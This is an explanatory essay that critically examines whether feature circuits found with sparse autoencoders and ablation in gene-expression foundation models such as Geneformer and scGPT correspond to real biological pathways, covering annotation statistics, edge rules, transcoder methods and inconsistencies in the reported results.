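# Do feature circuits in gene-expression foundation models reflect real biology?

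## Gene-expression models, sparse features and biological annotation

Single-cell foundation models, such as Geneformer and scGPT, are large neural networks that learn from the gene-expression profiles of millions of individual cells. Each profile records which genes a cell was using and how strongly. Biologists use these models to label cell types, predict how a cell will respond when someone switches off a gene, and infer which genes control which. More recently, a few researchers have tried to find biology in the models' internal activity. They split this activity into thousands of features, give the features biological names, and switch them off one at a time to see which others change. The resulting chains, called feature circuits, often look like textbook pathways, but researchers disagree about whether they describe anything that happens in cells.

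In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) switched off a feature labelled "DNA Repair" in layer 0, Geneformer's earliest layer, while running 200 leukaemia cells through the model. A layer 6 feature labelled "Kinetochore" then fell, with an average drop about three and a half times the standard deviation across cells. A kinetochore is the protein structure that attaches a dividing cell's chromosomes to the fibres that pull them apart. Cells with unrepaired DNA damage delay dividing, and Kendiukhov, who has written much of the work on these circuits, interprets the link as Geneformer's representation of that safeguard. But genes for repairing DNA and genes for building kinetochores are both active in multiplying cells, so a model that had learned only which genes tend to be active together could well contain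 the same link.

A model that predicts biological data well may have picked up regularities that biologists have missed, which is a reason to look inside it. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Sam Zimmerman likens interpretability to a microscope and describes a success with a model of protein sequences. One feature in that model responded to a short pattern called the Nudix box motif. It also responded to a protein whose database entry didn't list the motif, and a second database confirmed that the motif was there. Circuits in expression models need more evidence than this, because the motif is part of the sequence that the protein model takes as input, whereas an expression model's input is RNA levels, which don't record one gene acting on another. Zimmerman also warns that validation in biology requires laboratory experiments as well as computational scores.

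### Expression profiles

To make a profile, a laboratory isolates single cells, captures some of the RNA molecules in each and sequences them. The result for each cell is a list of about 20,000 counts, one per protein-coding gene, of the RNA molecules captured from that gene. Most counts are zero, often around nine in ten. A zero can mean that the gene was silent or that the cell held a few RNA copies and the procedure missed them, and it is impossible to tell which from the count alone.

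Counts also depend on sequencing depth, the total number of molecules that the machine reads from a cell. If one cell yields twice as many reads as another, most of its counts are higher and some of its zeros become positive counts, even if the two cells are biologically identical. So the counts of two genes can rise and fall together across cells because of measurement as well as biology. This joint variation is called co-expression, whatever its cause.

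Most of the circuit work uses cells from two sources. K562 is a line of human leukaemia cells grown in the laboratory. Tabula Sapiens is an atlas of cells from many human organs, and Kendiukhov used its immune, kidney and lung cells.

### Geneformer and scGPT

Both models are transformers, the architecture behind chatbots. A transformer passes a sequence of tokens through a stack of layers, and here each token represents a gene. At every layer the model has one vector, a long list of numbers, for each gene in the cell, and the next layer updates each vector using the others. The same gene can therefore have different vectors in different cells. For example, a cell-division gene has a different vector in a dividing cell than in a resting cell.

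The models differ in how they take in the counts. The current Geneformer, described in *Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions* (Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026), receives each cell as a ranked list of gene names, without the expression values. The ranking is based on each gene's expression in the cell divided by the median of that gene's non-zero values across the whole training set. Genes with no detected RNA are left out. The division lowers the rank of "housekeeping" genes, which are highly expressed in nearly all cells, and raises the rank of genes that are unusually active in this cell. During training, 15% of the genes in each list are hidden, and the model predicts from the rest which of 20,271 genes belongs at each hidden position.

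Ranking removes much, but not all, of the effect of sequencing depth. When Chen and colleagues compared the same samples on two sequencing platforms, one of which detected far fewer genes per cell, Geneformer's summary vectors for whole cells differed between the platforms.

scGPT keeps a coarse version of the expression level. As Szałata, Hrovatin and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers in single-cell omics*, explain, it sorts the values within each cell into bins that each hold an equal share of the expressed genes, so that the top bin always means "among the highest in this cell". The enlarged copy of scGPT in *OCCAM* (2026) uses 51 levels, and passes the level through an encoder built for continuous numbers. That is probably why Kendiukhov describes scGPT's input as continuous. Both ranking and binning throw away some resolution.

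scGPT's training task is to fill in hidden expression values. In the notation of *Cell-JEPA* (2026), the quantity to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{j\in U}\left(\mathrm{MLP}(h_j)-v_j\right)^2$$

where $U$ is the set of hidden genes, $v_j$ is the true value for gene $j$, $h_j$ is the model's final vector for that gene, and MLP is a small network that turns the vector into a single predicted value. In words, it is the average squared error on the hidden genes.

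*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026), the companion paper to the circuit study, catalogues features in both models but misdescribes how Geneformer V2-316M, the version under study, was trained. It lists the training task as next-token prediction, in which a model guesses each item from the ones before it, and the training set as about 30 million cells. Chen and colleagues trained this version by masking, on about 104 million cells; 30 million is the figure for the 2021 original. Kendiukhov's own circuit code loads the network as a masked model. The error undermines Kendiukhov's explanation of which Geneformer features have the most connections, because that explanation relies on next-token prediction. It also makes the two models look more different than they are, since both learn by hiding some of a cell's genes and predicting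 them from the rest.

Chen and colleagues also left malignant cells and immortalised cell lines out of Geneformer's training set, because heavy mutation may change what genes do. K562 is both malignant and immortalised, so the link from DNA repair to kinetochore comes from a kind of cell that Geneformer was not trained on.

The masking task rewards a model for predicting hidden genes correctly. If several cell-division genes rank high in a cell's list, the cell is probably dividing, and a hidden gene nearby is more likely to be another division gene. Knowing which gene switches on which might help with such predictions, but a model that predicts the right gene scores just as well if its causal account is wrong.

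### Sparse autoencoders

At each layer, Geneformer represents each gene in a cell as a vector with 1,152 entries. Single entries seldom have a clear meaning. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction, nearly at right angles to the others. The directions overlap slightly, but this causes little interference as long as only a few concepts are active at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network meant to recover those directions.

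Kendiukhov used a type called TopK. Write $\mathbf{x}$ for the vector of 1,152 numbers and $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ for the average such vector in the training data. The SAE computes

$$\mathbf{h} = W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$$

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{TopK}_{32}(\mathbf{h})$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z} + \boldsymbol{\mu}$$

The first line turns the 1,152 numbers into 4,608 scores. The second keeps the 32 largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The third rebuilds the original vector from those 32 scores. Training adjusts the matrices $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ and the offset $\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$ to reduce the squared error $\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2$.

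Each of the 4,608 columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a feature, a direction in Geneformer's space with its length fixed at one. Together, the features form the layer's dictionary. A feature's activation is its entry in $\mathbf{z}$, which measures how much of that direction the SAE used for this gene in this cell. Ablating a feature means setting its entry in $\mathbf{z}$ to zero, rebuilding the vector and running the rest of Geneformer on the result.

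Kendiukhov trained a separate SAE for each of Geneformer's 18 layers, so feature 3717 in layer 0 is unrelated to feature 3717 in layer 6. Each SAE was trained on a million gene positions sampled from 2,000 K562 cells. For scGPT, whose vectors have 512 entries, the same method gives 2,048 features per layer, again with 32 active. The training cells for scGPT's SAEs came from Tabula Sapiens.

Nothing in this procedure refers to biology. Training minimizes the error in a sparse description of the model's vectors, so if sequencing depth or a quirk of the cell line accounts for much of the variation in those vectors, the SAE is likely to learn features for it. The Geneformer SAEs also reproduce only 77% to 85% of the variance, depending on the layer, and no feature or circuit captures the rest.

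### How a feature gets its name

Biological annotation comes afterwards, from databases that assign genes to processes. For each feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes on which it is most active on average and compared them with five of these databases. The counts below are totals across all 18 layers in the Geneformer half of the feature catalogue.

| Database | What an entry records | Significant matches |
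|---|---|---|
| Gene Ontology (GO), Biological Process | A gene takes part in a process, such as DNA repair | 145,106 |
| KEGG | A gene has a place on a pathway map | 34,486 |
| Reactome | A gene's product takes part in a set of molecular reactions | 154,253 |
| STRING | Two proteins are associated, physically or functionally | 3,924 |
| TRRUST | A transcription factor regulates a target gene | 2,222 |

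TRRUST, which covers transcription factors (proteins that turn other genes up or down), is the only one of the five databases devoted to which gene controls which. It supplies well under 1% of the matches. GO and Reactome supply almost nine in ten, and they mostly record which genes take part in the same process. A feature's name therefore indicates what sort of genes the feature responds to, but not what those genes do to each other.

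The comparison itself is an enrichment test, here a one-sided Fisher's exact test. Suppose there are 20,000 genes in all, that 200 of them carry some term, and that 4 of a feature's top 20 genes are among those 200. Twenty genes picked at random would include 20 × 200/20,000 = 0.2 of them on average. The chance of getting four or more is

$$P(X\ge 4)=\sum_{i=4}^{20}\frac{\binom{200}{i}\binom{19{,}800}{20-i}}{\binom{20{,}000}{20}}\approx 0.00004$$

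Each fraction is the number of ways to draw exactly $i$ genes from the 200 and the rest from the other 19,800, divided by the number of ways to draw any 20 genes.

The example's p-value is small, but the databases contain thousands of terms, and testing 5,000 irrelevant terms at the usual 5% level would yield about 250 false matches. Kendiukhov therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false matches to about 5% of those it accepts. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no bigger than its rank times 0.05/$m$, and accepts everything up to that point. With 1,000 terms, any p-value of 0.00005 or less passes whatever the others are, so the example passes. With 5,000 terms, that threshold falls to 0.00001, and the example passes only if several other terms also have small p-values. Often they do, because GO's terms nest inside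 one another. For example, the genes of the spindle checkpoint also belong to the terms for the mitotic cell cycle and the cell cycle.

The result depends heavily on what counts as "all genes". If the cells express only 8,000 genes, including all 200 of the term's genes, the expected number of matches out of 20 rises from 0.2 to 0.5, and the p-value for the same 4 matches rises from 0.00004 to about 0.0013. Genes that are silent in K562 cells could not have reached a feature's top 20, so counting them in the background makes the match look more surprising than it is. Kendiukhov does not specify in the methods which background the tests used.

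Even a sound test usually leaves more than one possible label for a feature. In layer 0 of Geneformer, the features with any matching terms have about nine each, so giving a feature a short name means choosing among them. In *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, Schuster (2025) introduced a tool that automates the linking of features to gene sets. This makes the step faster and more uniform, but a list of twenty genes can still have more than one interpretation.

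The "DNA Repair" feature from the opening example is number 3717 in layer 0. Kendiukhov's feature catalogue lists it as "Cell cycle (G2/M)", where G2/M is the point at which a cell goes from preparing to divide to dividing. Its top genes in the catalogue are CDK1, CDC20, DLGAP5 and PBK, which are best known for their part in cell division. Another layer-0 feature, number 3607, is labelled "DNA replication / repair", and its top genes do include a classic repair gene, RAD51. Both names for 3717 may be correct, because one gene list can match both terms. But under the catalogue's name, the link runs from cell division to the kinetochore, which is part of the cell-division machinery, and the interpretation that DNA damage delays division depends on the "DNA Repair" label.

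### Three meanings of "real"

When people disagree over whether a circuit like this one is real, they may be making quite different claims.

The most modest interpretation is that the circuit is faithful to the model's computation. The kinetochore feature would then fall because Geneformer uses feature 3717 to compute it, not because of a side effect of how the experimenter altered the vector. This claim is only about the model, so experiments on the model are enough to settle it, and it could be true even if the model had been trained on scrambled data.

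Reflecting real biology can also mean that the circuit matches known groupings of genes, with the features at its two ends standing for processes that biologists already group together. Kendiukhov's main score for circuits, the shared-term fraction, measures this kind of match. Among links whose two features are both annotated, it is the share in which the features have at least one database term in common. A high score doesn't require that either process influence the other. For example, two proteins can sit side by side in the kinetochore and share a dozen terms without either one's gene affecting the other's.

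The strongest claim is that the circuit matches cause and effect in cells. If it does, lowering the activity of the genes behind the first feature in a living cell should change the activity of the genes behind the second, in the direction the circuit implies. Work on the model or the databases cannot establish this without data from experiments that intervene on cells.

The experiment that comes up most often is the CRISPRi screen, which uses a disabled form of the gene-editing protein Cas9 to block transcription of a chosen gene without cutting the DNA. Researchers treat a large pool of cells so that each typically has one gene turned down, then sequence the cells individually to learn which gene was turned down and how all the others responded. Kendiukhov relies on a screen of K562 cells by Replogle and colleagues, and compares the circuits with a portion of it that has 643,413 cells and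 2,023 target genes. The screen's control cells, which serve as the baseline for comparison, also supplied the data for the K562 SAEs and the input for the circuit from DNA repair to kinetochore.

Kendiukhov notes that such a screen captures only the state in which cells settle after the knockdown, so a changed gene may be several steps away from the one that the researchers turned down. The screen also measures only RNA. When a damaged cell stops dividing, much of the signalling consists of proteins chemically modifying other proteins, which need not change any gene's RNA count. A screen can therefore test whether turning down the genes behind feature 3717 changes the RNA of kinetochore genes, but the safeguard that Kendiukhov sees in the link operates largely at the protein level, which neither the screen nor Geneformer's training data records.

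## How a feature circuit is traced and scored

The link from feature 3717 to the kinetochore feature comes from running Geneformer twice on each cell, once untouched and once with the feature removed. For one source feature and one cell, Kendiukhov's procedure is as follows:

1. Run the cell through the whole model and store the vectors at every layer.
2. At the source layer, encode each gene's vector with that layer's SAE. Decode the result twice, once as it stands and once with the chosen feature set to zero, and take the difference.
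3. Add this difference to the original vectors and run the later layers on the result.
4. At each later layer, encode the vectors from both runs with that layer's SAE and record how much each feature's activation changed.

Kendiukhov repeats this for 200 cells, keeping a running mean and variance of each change.

Because the SAE's decoder is a weighted sum of features, everything in step 2 cancels except the ablated feature:

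$$\boldsymbol{\delta} = (W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z}'+\boldsymbol{\mu})-(W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z}+\boldsymbol{\mu}) = -z_f\,\mathbf{w}_f$$

Here $\mathbf{z}'$ is $\mathbf{z}$ with feature $f$ set to zero, $z_f$ is the feature's activation and $\mathbf{w}_f$ is its direction. The later layers therefore receive the original vector minus one feature's contribution, not the SAE's reconstruction. If Kendiukhov had passed on the reconstruction, its error would also have affected later features.

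Where the feature is inactive, $z_f$ is zero and the vector stays the same. A K562 cell's list has about 2,000 genes, and with 32 of 4,608 features active on each gene, the average feature is active on only about 14 genes. Attention, the part of each layer that passes information between genes, can then spread the change to the other genes. The method produces one number per cell for each later feature, but Kendiukhov doesn't explain how it combines the 2,000 gene positions.

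### The edge rule

For each source and each later feature $j$, Kendiukhov computes

$$d_j=\frac{\bar{\Delta}_j}{s_j}$$

where $\bar{\Delta}_j$ is the mean change across the cells and $s_j$ is a standard deviation. The pair counts as an edge if $|d_j|$ is above 0.5 and the change has the same sign as the mean in more than 70% of cells.

Kendiukhov calls this quantity Cohen's $d$, which normally divides the gap between two groups by the spread of the measurements within them. But the procedure tracks only the variance of the changes, so $d$ here measures how consistent a change is from cell to cell. If ablation lowers one target by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.002, $d$ is −5, a very strong edge. If it lowers another target by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5, $d$ is −0.4 and there is no edge, although the drop is a hundred times larger. The kinetochore feature's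 $d$ of −3.47 means that it fell by a similar amount in nearly every cell, though that amount may have been small.

The sign condition adds little to this. If the changes follow a bell curve, a $|d|$ of 0.5 implies the same sign in 69% of cells. The condition mainly excludes cases where a few extreme cells produce the average.

With 200 cells, a $|d|$ of 0.5 lies about seven standard errors from zero, so sampling noise should create few edges. The same rule excludes much less noise with fewer cells. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, applied it to 4,065 features in Geneformer's layer 5, using 20 cells and measuring three later layers, and found 1,393,850 edges. If a target's changes followed a bell curve centered on zero, 20 cells would give a $|d|$ above 0.5 nearly 4% of the time and would meet both conditions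 about 2% of the time. The median feature in the exhaustive map has 284 edges out of roughly 13,800 possible targets, or 2.1%. Chance could therefore account for much of that map, though its most connected feature, with 2,138 edges, far exceeds the chance rate.

### Four conditions

At each source layer, Kendiukhov chose the 30 features with the most and strongest database matches, a choice that favours well-studied biology. Kendiukhov also varied the model, the cells used to train the dictionary and the cells used as input. The mixed dictionary in the table was trained on equal numbers of K562 and Tabula Sapiens gene positions.

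| Model | Dictionary | Input cells | Source features | Stated edges | Mean size of *d* | Edges where ablation lowers the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneformer | K562 | K562 | 120 | 52,116 | 1.05 | 80.1% |
| Geneformer | Mixed | K562 | 90 | 8,298 | 0.98 | 79.9% |
| Geneformer | Mixed | Tabula Sapiens | 90 | 5,098 | 0.72 | 89.4% |
| scGPT | Tabula Sapiens | Tabula Sapiens | 90 | 31,380 | 1.40 | 65.5% |

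Together these make 96,892 edges from 80,191 forward passes (runs of a cell through a model), which took under 15 hours on Apple hardware. The raw edge counts aren't comparable between rows, because the mixed dictionary exists for only four of Geneformer's layers, while the other dictionaries cover every layer. The two models can't be compared cleanly either, because no scGPT run shares both its input cells and its dictionary's training cells with a Geneformer run.

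The two mixed-dictionary runs differ only in the input cells. When the input changed from K562 to Tabula Sapiens, edges from layer 0 to layer 5 fell from 236 to 75 per source feature, and the average effect weakened. Kendiukhov suggests that the chosen features matter less in unfamiliar cells. The result could also come from how $d$ is defined. The Tabula Sapiens sample spans 88 cell types, whereas K562 is a single cell line, so the changes probably vary more from cell to cell. That would lower $d$ even if the average change were the same.

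### What "inhibitory" means

Kendiukhov labels an edge "inhibitory" when ablating the source lowers the target, so the source of an "inhibitory" edge was supporting its target. This is the reverse of the biological meaning, in which removing an inhibitor makes its target rise. For example, the "inhibitory" edge from feature 3717 to the kinetochore feature implies that feature 3717 normally makes the kinetochore feature more active.

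Kendiukhov's plain-language account, *Sparse autoencoders for single cell models*, is consistent with this and describes the pattern as "mutual dependency, not competition". Although the label suggests otherwise, the "inhibitory dominance" in the circuit paper's title therefore means that most recorded edges are supportive.

The paper calls the remaining edges, where ablating the source feature raises the target's activation, "excitatory". Kendiukhov attributes them to the release of features that the source had been suppressing. Some may instead arise because the SAE keeps only the 32 largest feature scores for each gene. When one feature drops out of the top 32, another replaces it, and the replacement's recorded activation jumps from zero even if its score has barely changed.

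### Edge counts that don't add up

For Geneformer with the K562 dictionary, Kendiukhov also lists the edges by source layer: 73,769 from layer 0, 41,684 from layer 5, 30,981 from layer 11 and 18,438 from layer 15. These counts add up to 164,872, more than three times the stated total of 52,116. The scGPT counts by layer add up to 102,547, but the stated total is 31,380.

Kendiukhov describes the total as the union of all significant edges across source layers. Edges that start in different layers can't be duplicates, so taking the union shouldn't remove any. The counts for individual features also fit only the larger figures. Seven scGPT features alone have 30,777 edges. If the stated total were complete, the other 83 sources would have about 600 between them.

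Neither the paper nor its supplement explains the gap. My guess is that each source feature was limited to 50 edges in each later layer. The four totals could then be at most 55,500, 9,000, 9,000 and 31,500. All the stated totals are below these limits, three of them by less than 10%. If there was such a cap and it kept the strongest edges, the average effects and sign percentages in the table and the biological scores describe only those edges.

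The same confusion appears in the exhaustive study, where Kendiukhov attributes all 52,116 edges to 30 features in layer 5 and reports a 27-fold increase over that number. In the circuit paper, that number is the total for 120 features in four layers.

### The shared-term fraction

Let $E$ be the set of edges and $T_i$ the set of terms that feature $i$ matched in the enrichment tests. Kendiukhov's shared-term fraction is then

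$$S=\frac{\left|\{(i,j)\in E:\ T_i\cap T_j\neq\varnothing\}\right|}{\left|\{(i,j)\in E:\ T_i\neq\varnothing\ \text{and}\ T_j\neq\varnothing\}\right|}$$

The denominator includes only edges with terms at both ends. For Geneformer with the K562 dictionary, this excludes 40% of the stated edges, and the fraction is 16,507 out of 31,176, or 52.9%.

The score does not depend on an edge's strength, sign or direction, or on how many terms the two features share, as long as they share at least one. An edge between two features that share only a broad term such as "cell cycle" counts as much as the edge between feature 3717 and a "DNA Damage Response" feature in layer 1, even though that pair shares 113 terms.

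### What an ablation can reveal about the model

The main strength of ablation is that the model's own later layers produce the result. An edge that isn't noise is therefore a causal effect of the intervention on the model, which co-activation between two features couldn't establish.

It is harder to tell how the effect came about. Each transformer layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so a direction removed at layer 0 can still be missing in later layers even if no layer has used it. The activation of a later feature whose direction overlaps slightly with the missing one would then fall by a small, consistent amount, and the edge rule favors consistent changes. Removing random directions of the same length would show how many edges arise from any small disturbance, but Kendiukhov reports no such control.

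An edge also combines the effects of every route from source to target. *Sparse autoencoders for single cell models* presents the DNA repair circuit as a chain: feature 3717 affects the damage-response feature in layer 1, which affects the kinetochore feature in layer 6. In the circuit paper, both edges start at feature 3717, and none could start in layer 1 because Kendiukhov never ablated a feature there. To test the chain, one would ablate feature 3717 while holding the layer 1 feature at its normal value, and check whether the kinetochore feature still fell.

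Removing features one at a time can also miss cases where several of them carry the same information. In the exhaustive study, Kendiukhov looked for this by ablating related features in threes:

$$R_{ABC}=\frac{|d_{ABC}|}{|d_A|+|d_B|+|d_C|}$$

The ratio averaged 0.59 for three features from the same pathway and about 0.75 for pairs, and Kendiukhov concludes that the model is massively redundant. But if $d$ is the mean change divided by its standard deviation, as in the circuit study, ratios like these can appear without any redundancy. Suppose three features have equal effects that add up and vary independently between cells. Ablating all three triples the mean change but multiplies the standard deviation by only $\sqrt{3}$. The ratio is then $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.58, and for pairs it is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71. Both are close to what Kendiukhov found. Comparing the mean changes themselves would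 be a better test of redundancy.

### Transcoder circuits in Cell2Sentence

Ablation does not show the steps between source and target. In *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Hosokawa, Kawakami and colleagues (2025) tried to trace those steps in a version of Cell2Sentence that predicts cell types. Cell2Sentence is a language model that reads a cell as text, with the gene names ordered mainly by expression.

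Besides attention, each transformer layer contains an MLP, a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. Its many interacting units make it hard to follow one feature's influence through it. A transcoder is a wider network, with few features active at a time, that learns to imitate the MLP. An SAE learns to reproduce its own input $\mathbf{x}$, whereas a transcoder learns to predict the MLP's output from that input, by minimising

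$$\mathcal{L}=\|\hat{\mathbf{x}}-\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x})\|_2^2+\lambda\|\mathbf{z}\|_1$$

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance.

With transcoders in place of the MLPs, the direct contribution of feature $i$ in layer $l$ to feature $j$ in a later layer $l'$ is a simple product:

$$z^{(l,i)}(\mathbf{x})\,\left(\mathbf{f}_{\text{dec}}^{(l,i)}\cdot\mathbf{f}_{\text{enc}}^{(l',j)}\right)$$

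The first factor is how active the earlier feature is on this input. The second is how well the direction the earlier feature writes matches the direction the later feature reads, which is the same for every input. A similar formula gives the contributions that pass through attention from one position to another. To build a circuit, a researcher starts at a feature of interest, keeps its largest contributors, and repeats this step for each of them.

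*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024), which introduced this method, illustrates the benefit of the fixed factor with a feature for Polish surnames. Ablating this feature on one text may show that a later feature depends on it there. It doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether the Polish feature sometimes activates without any effect. The transcoder's weights give the direct connections for all inputs at once. Kendiukhov's edges are instead averages over the 200 cells in the experiment.

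However, the circuit describes a substitute for the model, and in Cell2Sentence the substitute is a rough approximation. When Hosokawa and colleagues replaced every MLP with its transcoder, the prediction loss rose from 2.48 to 4.63. Removing the MLPs altogether raised it to 12.67, so the transcoders capture much of what the MLPs contribute. Still, if the loss is in the usual natural-log units, the substitute typically gives the correct next token less than an eighth of the probability that the original does. One remedy is a "local" replacement model, which the interpretability company Goodfire describes in *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*. It adds the transcoder's error back for the input under study, which restores the MLP's exact output but leaves the error unexplained.

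Cell2Sentence's features were also less biological than Geneformer's. Cell2Sentence splits gene names into fragments, and many features respond to those fragments. One fires on the "OL" in GOLGA4 and GOLPH3, and another on a "2" at the end of a gene's name. Geneformer and scGPT avoid this problem because each gene is a single token. Hosokawa and colleagues judged that seven of 20 randomly chosen features in layer 12 of Cell2Sentence consistently picked out particular genes or gene families.

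Hosokawa and colleagues traced a circuit for one endothelial cell, the type that lines blood vessels, from a heart atlas. They gave the model the cell's top 128 genes, and its output was "endothelial cell of artery". They then traced back from a strongly active feature at the end of the prompt and found large contributions from the genes VWF, PTPRB and SPARCL1, all closely associated with endothelial cells. The model seems to have used sensible evidence, but all three gene names were in the prompt. The circuit therefore indicates which input genes supported the output, and doesn't show that the model represents any influence of one gene on another. Hosokawa and colleagues report no test of whether removing these features changed the output.

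Recent work on language models raises a further doubt about transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many transcoder features closely match a single neuron of the original MLP. Of the roughly 32,000 features in one transcoder, 9,800 closely matched a feature in a second transcoder trained from a different random start, and 7,600 of those also matched a neuron. The remaining features varied more between training runs and were a poor guide to how the MLP responds to small changes in its input. If the same holds for Cell2Sentence, retraining the transcoders could produce a noticeably different circuit for the same endothelial cell.

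## The view that the circuits reflect real biology

Kendiukhov argues that circuits are easier to check in expression models than in language models. Researchers who find a circuit in a language model often have nothing outside the model to compare it with, since nobody knows the correct internal steps for a task like finishing a sentence. But biologists have spent decades working out pathways in the laboratory, and have collected the results in databases and large perturbation screens. If a circuit inside Geneformer resembles a pathway that biologists established independently, Geneformer has probably learned something about that pathway from its training data.

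Kendiukhov also thinks that the usual benchmarks underestimate these models. Geneformer only outputs predictions of hidden genes, and making those predictions may require far more knowledge of cells than they reveal, whereas a chatbot's answers give a fair picture of what it can do. On this view, most of the biology is encoded in the internal vectors, and SAEs are a way to extract it.

The argument makes circuits testable, but a match with a screen is stronger evidence that a circuit reflects real biology than a shared database label is. In the version of the circuit study that *Bioinformatics* published in June 2026, Kendiukhov distinguishes "model-internal causality" from "biological causality".

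### Features that biologists can recognise

The feature catalogue is the broadest evidence for the biological view. Kendiukhov counts 82,525 features across Geneformer's 18 layers and 24,527 across scGPT's 12, excluding those that never activated on a held-out sample. At least one database term matches 52.4% of the Geneformer features and 31.0% of the scGPT features. In Geneformer, the rate is highest at layer 0 (58.6%), falls to 45.4% at layer 8, recovers to 56.2% at layer 11 and ends at 47.0%. Kendiukhov interprets the early layers as representing molecular machinery, the middle layers as holding more abstract intermediate results, and layers 10 to 12 as representing broader programmes such as cell differentiation.

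Some features are easy to interpret from their top genes, without a database. Feature 1573 in layer 0 is most active on MKI67, CENPF, TOP2A, CDK1 and AURKB, which any cell biologist would recognise as genes of dividing cells. Other features have less convincing labels. Feature 1116 is labelled "B cell activation", but the top genes Kendiukhov lists for it (ARL6IP4, SQSTM1 and JAK1) are active in many cell types, and K562 cells are not B cells.

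Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer packs at least 82,525 biological concepts into 1,152 dimensions, a compression of more than 70 to 1. The 82,525 is a total across 18 dictionaries, one for each layer. Within a layer the ratio is 4 to 1, which Kendiukhov set by choosing the dictionary size. Nearly half of the 82,525 match no biological term.

A related claim is that 99.8% of the features are invisible to singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard method that finds the directions along which the vectors vary most. Kendiukhov compared each layer's features with the top 50 SVD directions and counted a match when the cosine of the angle between them exceeded 0.7. These features lie nearly at right angles to one another, so only about two can be that close to any one direction, and at most roughly 100 of a layer's 4,608 features could have matched. The comparison shows that an SAE finds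 many more directions than a short list of SVD directions, which it is designed to do.

The grouping of features is more informative. For each pair of features in a layer, Kendiukhov computed the pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j)=\log_2\frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}$$

Here $P(i)$ is the share of gene positions on which feature $i$ is active, and $P(i,j)$ is the share on which both features are active. A PMI of 3 means the two features coincide eight times as often as they would if they were unrelated. A clustering algorithm then grouped the features into 141 co-activation modules in Geneformer (6 to 12 per layer) and 76 in scGPT (5 to 7 per layer). Kendiukhov labels the six modules in Geneformer's layer 0 as cell cycle and DNA replication, immune signalling, metabolism, translation, protein quality control, and cytoskeleton and adhesion.

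That is a sensible division of a cell's work, and the clustering used no biological labels, so the features seem to follow real groupings of genes. The modules are less useful for judging individual features. They include at least 96% of the features in every Geneformer layer, so almost every unannotated feature shares a module with annotated ones. Kendiukhov acknowledges that this may be nearly unavoidable with so few modules.

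### A DNA damage cascade and a protein breakdown cascade

Kendiukhov's most striking evidence is a set of circuits that resemble textbook pathways. The table shows one circuit from each model, with its reported edge strengths and shared database terms.

| Model | Ablated feature | Affected feature | *d* | Shared terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneformer | DNA Damage Response, layer 0 | DNA Damage Response, layer 5 | −3.84 | 72 |
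| Geneformer | DNA Damage Response, layer 5 | G2/M Transition, layer 17 | −2.66 | 75 |
| Geneformer | DNA Damage Response, layer 0 | G2/M Transition, layer 17 | −2.30 | 65 |
| scGPT | Protein Catabolism, layer 0 | Chromatin Organization, layer 1 | −8.19 | 161 |
| scGPT | Protein Catabolism, layer 0 | Chemical Stress Response, layer 2 | −3.12 | 152 |
| scGPT | Protein Catabolism, layer 0 | DNA Metabolism, layer 4 | −6.10 | 158 |
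| scGPT | DNA Metabolism, layer 4 | Macromolecule Biosynthesis, layer 6 | −3.51 | 153 |

The Geneformer edges come from the mixed dictionary with K562 cells as input. Kendiukhov interprets the cascade as the cell's own sequence of detecting damage, activating a checkpoint and stopping before division. The cascade has better support than the chain from feature 3717 through layer 1, because Kendiukhov ablated the middle feature as well as the first. With Tabula Sapiens cells as input, the first edge weakened to −1.30 but kept its sign, so it isn't specific to one leukaemia line.

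The sign of the last step seems to conflict with the biology, however. The damage response holds back the G2/M transition in a cell, but ablating Geneformer's damage-response feature lowers its G2/M feature, so the first feature supports the second. The mismatch may not matter if the G2/M feature responds to all the genes involved in the transition, including those that block it, but then the edge doesn't specifically represent arrest.

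Kendiukhov also describes the direct edge from layer 0 to layer 17 as a "skip connection" that bypasses layer 5. But an edge combines every route from source to target, including the one through layer 5, so it isn't evidence of a bypass.

The strongest edge that Kendiukhov highlights in either model is in the scGPT cascade. It runs from protein catabolism (the breakdown of proteins) to chromatin organization (the packaging of DNA, which affects which genes are active). Kendiukhov explains this edge with β-catenin, a protein that helps switch genes on. The proteasome, which breaks down proteins, destroys β-catenin unless a particular signal is present, so protein breakdown can affect gene activity. Kendiukhov interprets the whole cascade as a sequence of quality control, stress detection, DNA repair and recovery, similar to a cell's general response to stress.

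Measurements support only part of that order. Kendiukhov ablated scGPT features at layers 0, 4 and 8, so no experiment tested whether the stress feature in layer 2 affects the DNA feature in layer 4. The high counts of shared terms probably reflect overlap between Reactome's gene lists. The shared terms Kendiukhov mentions include β-catenin degradation, an immune pathway called ER-phagosome, and apoptosis (programmed cell death). Reactome lists the proteasome's subunits under all three, because each involves breaking down proteins. A few proteasome genes in both features' top-20 lists could produce dozens of shared terms, whatever else the features respond to.

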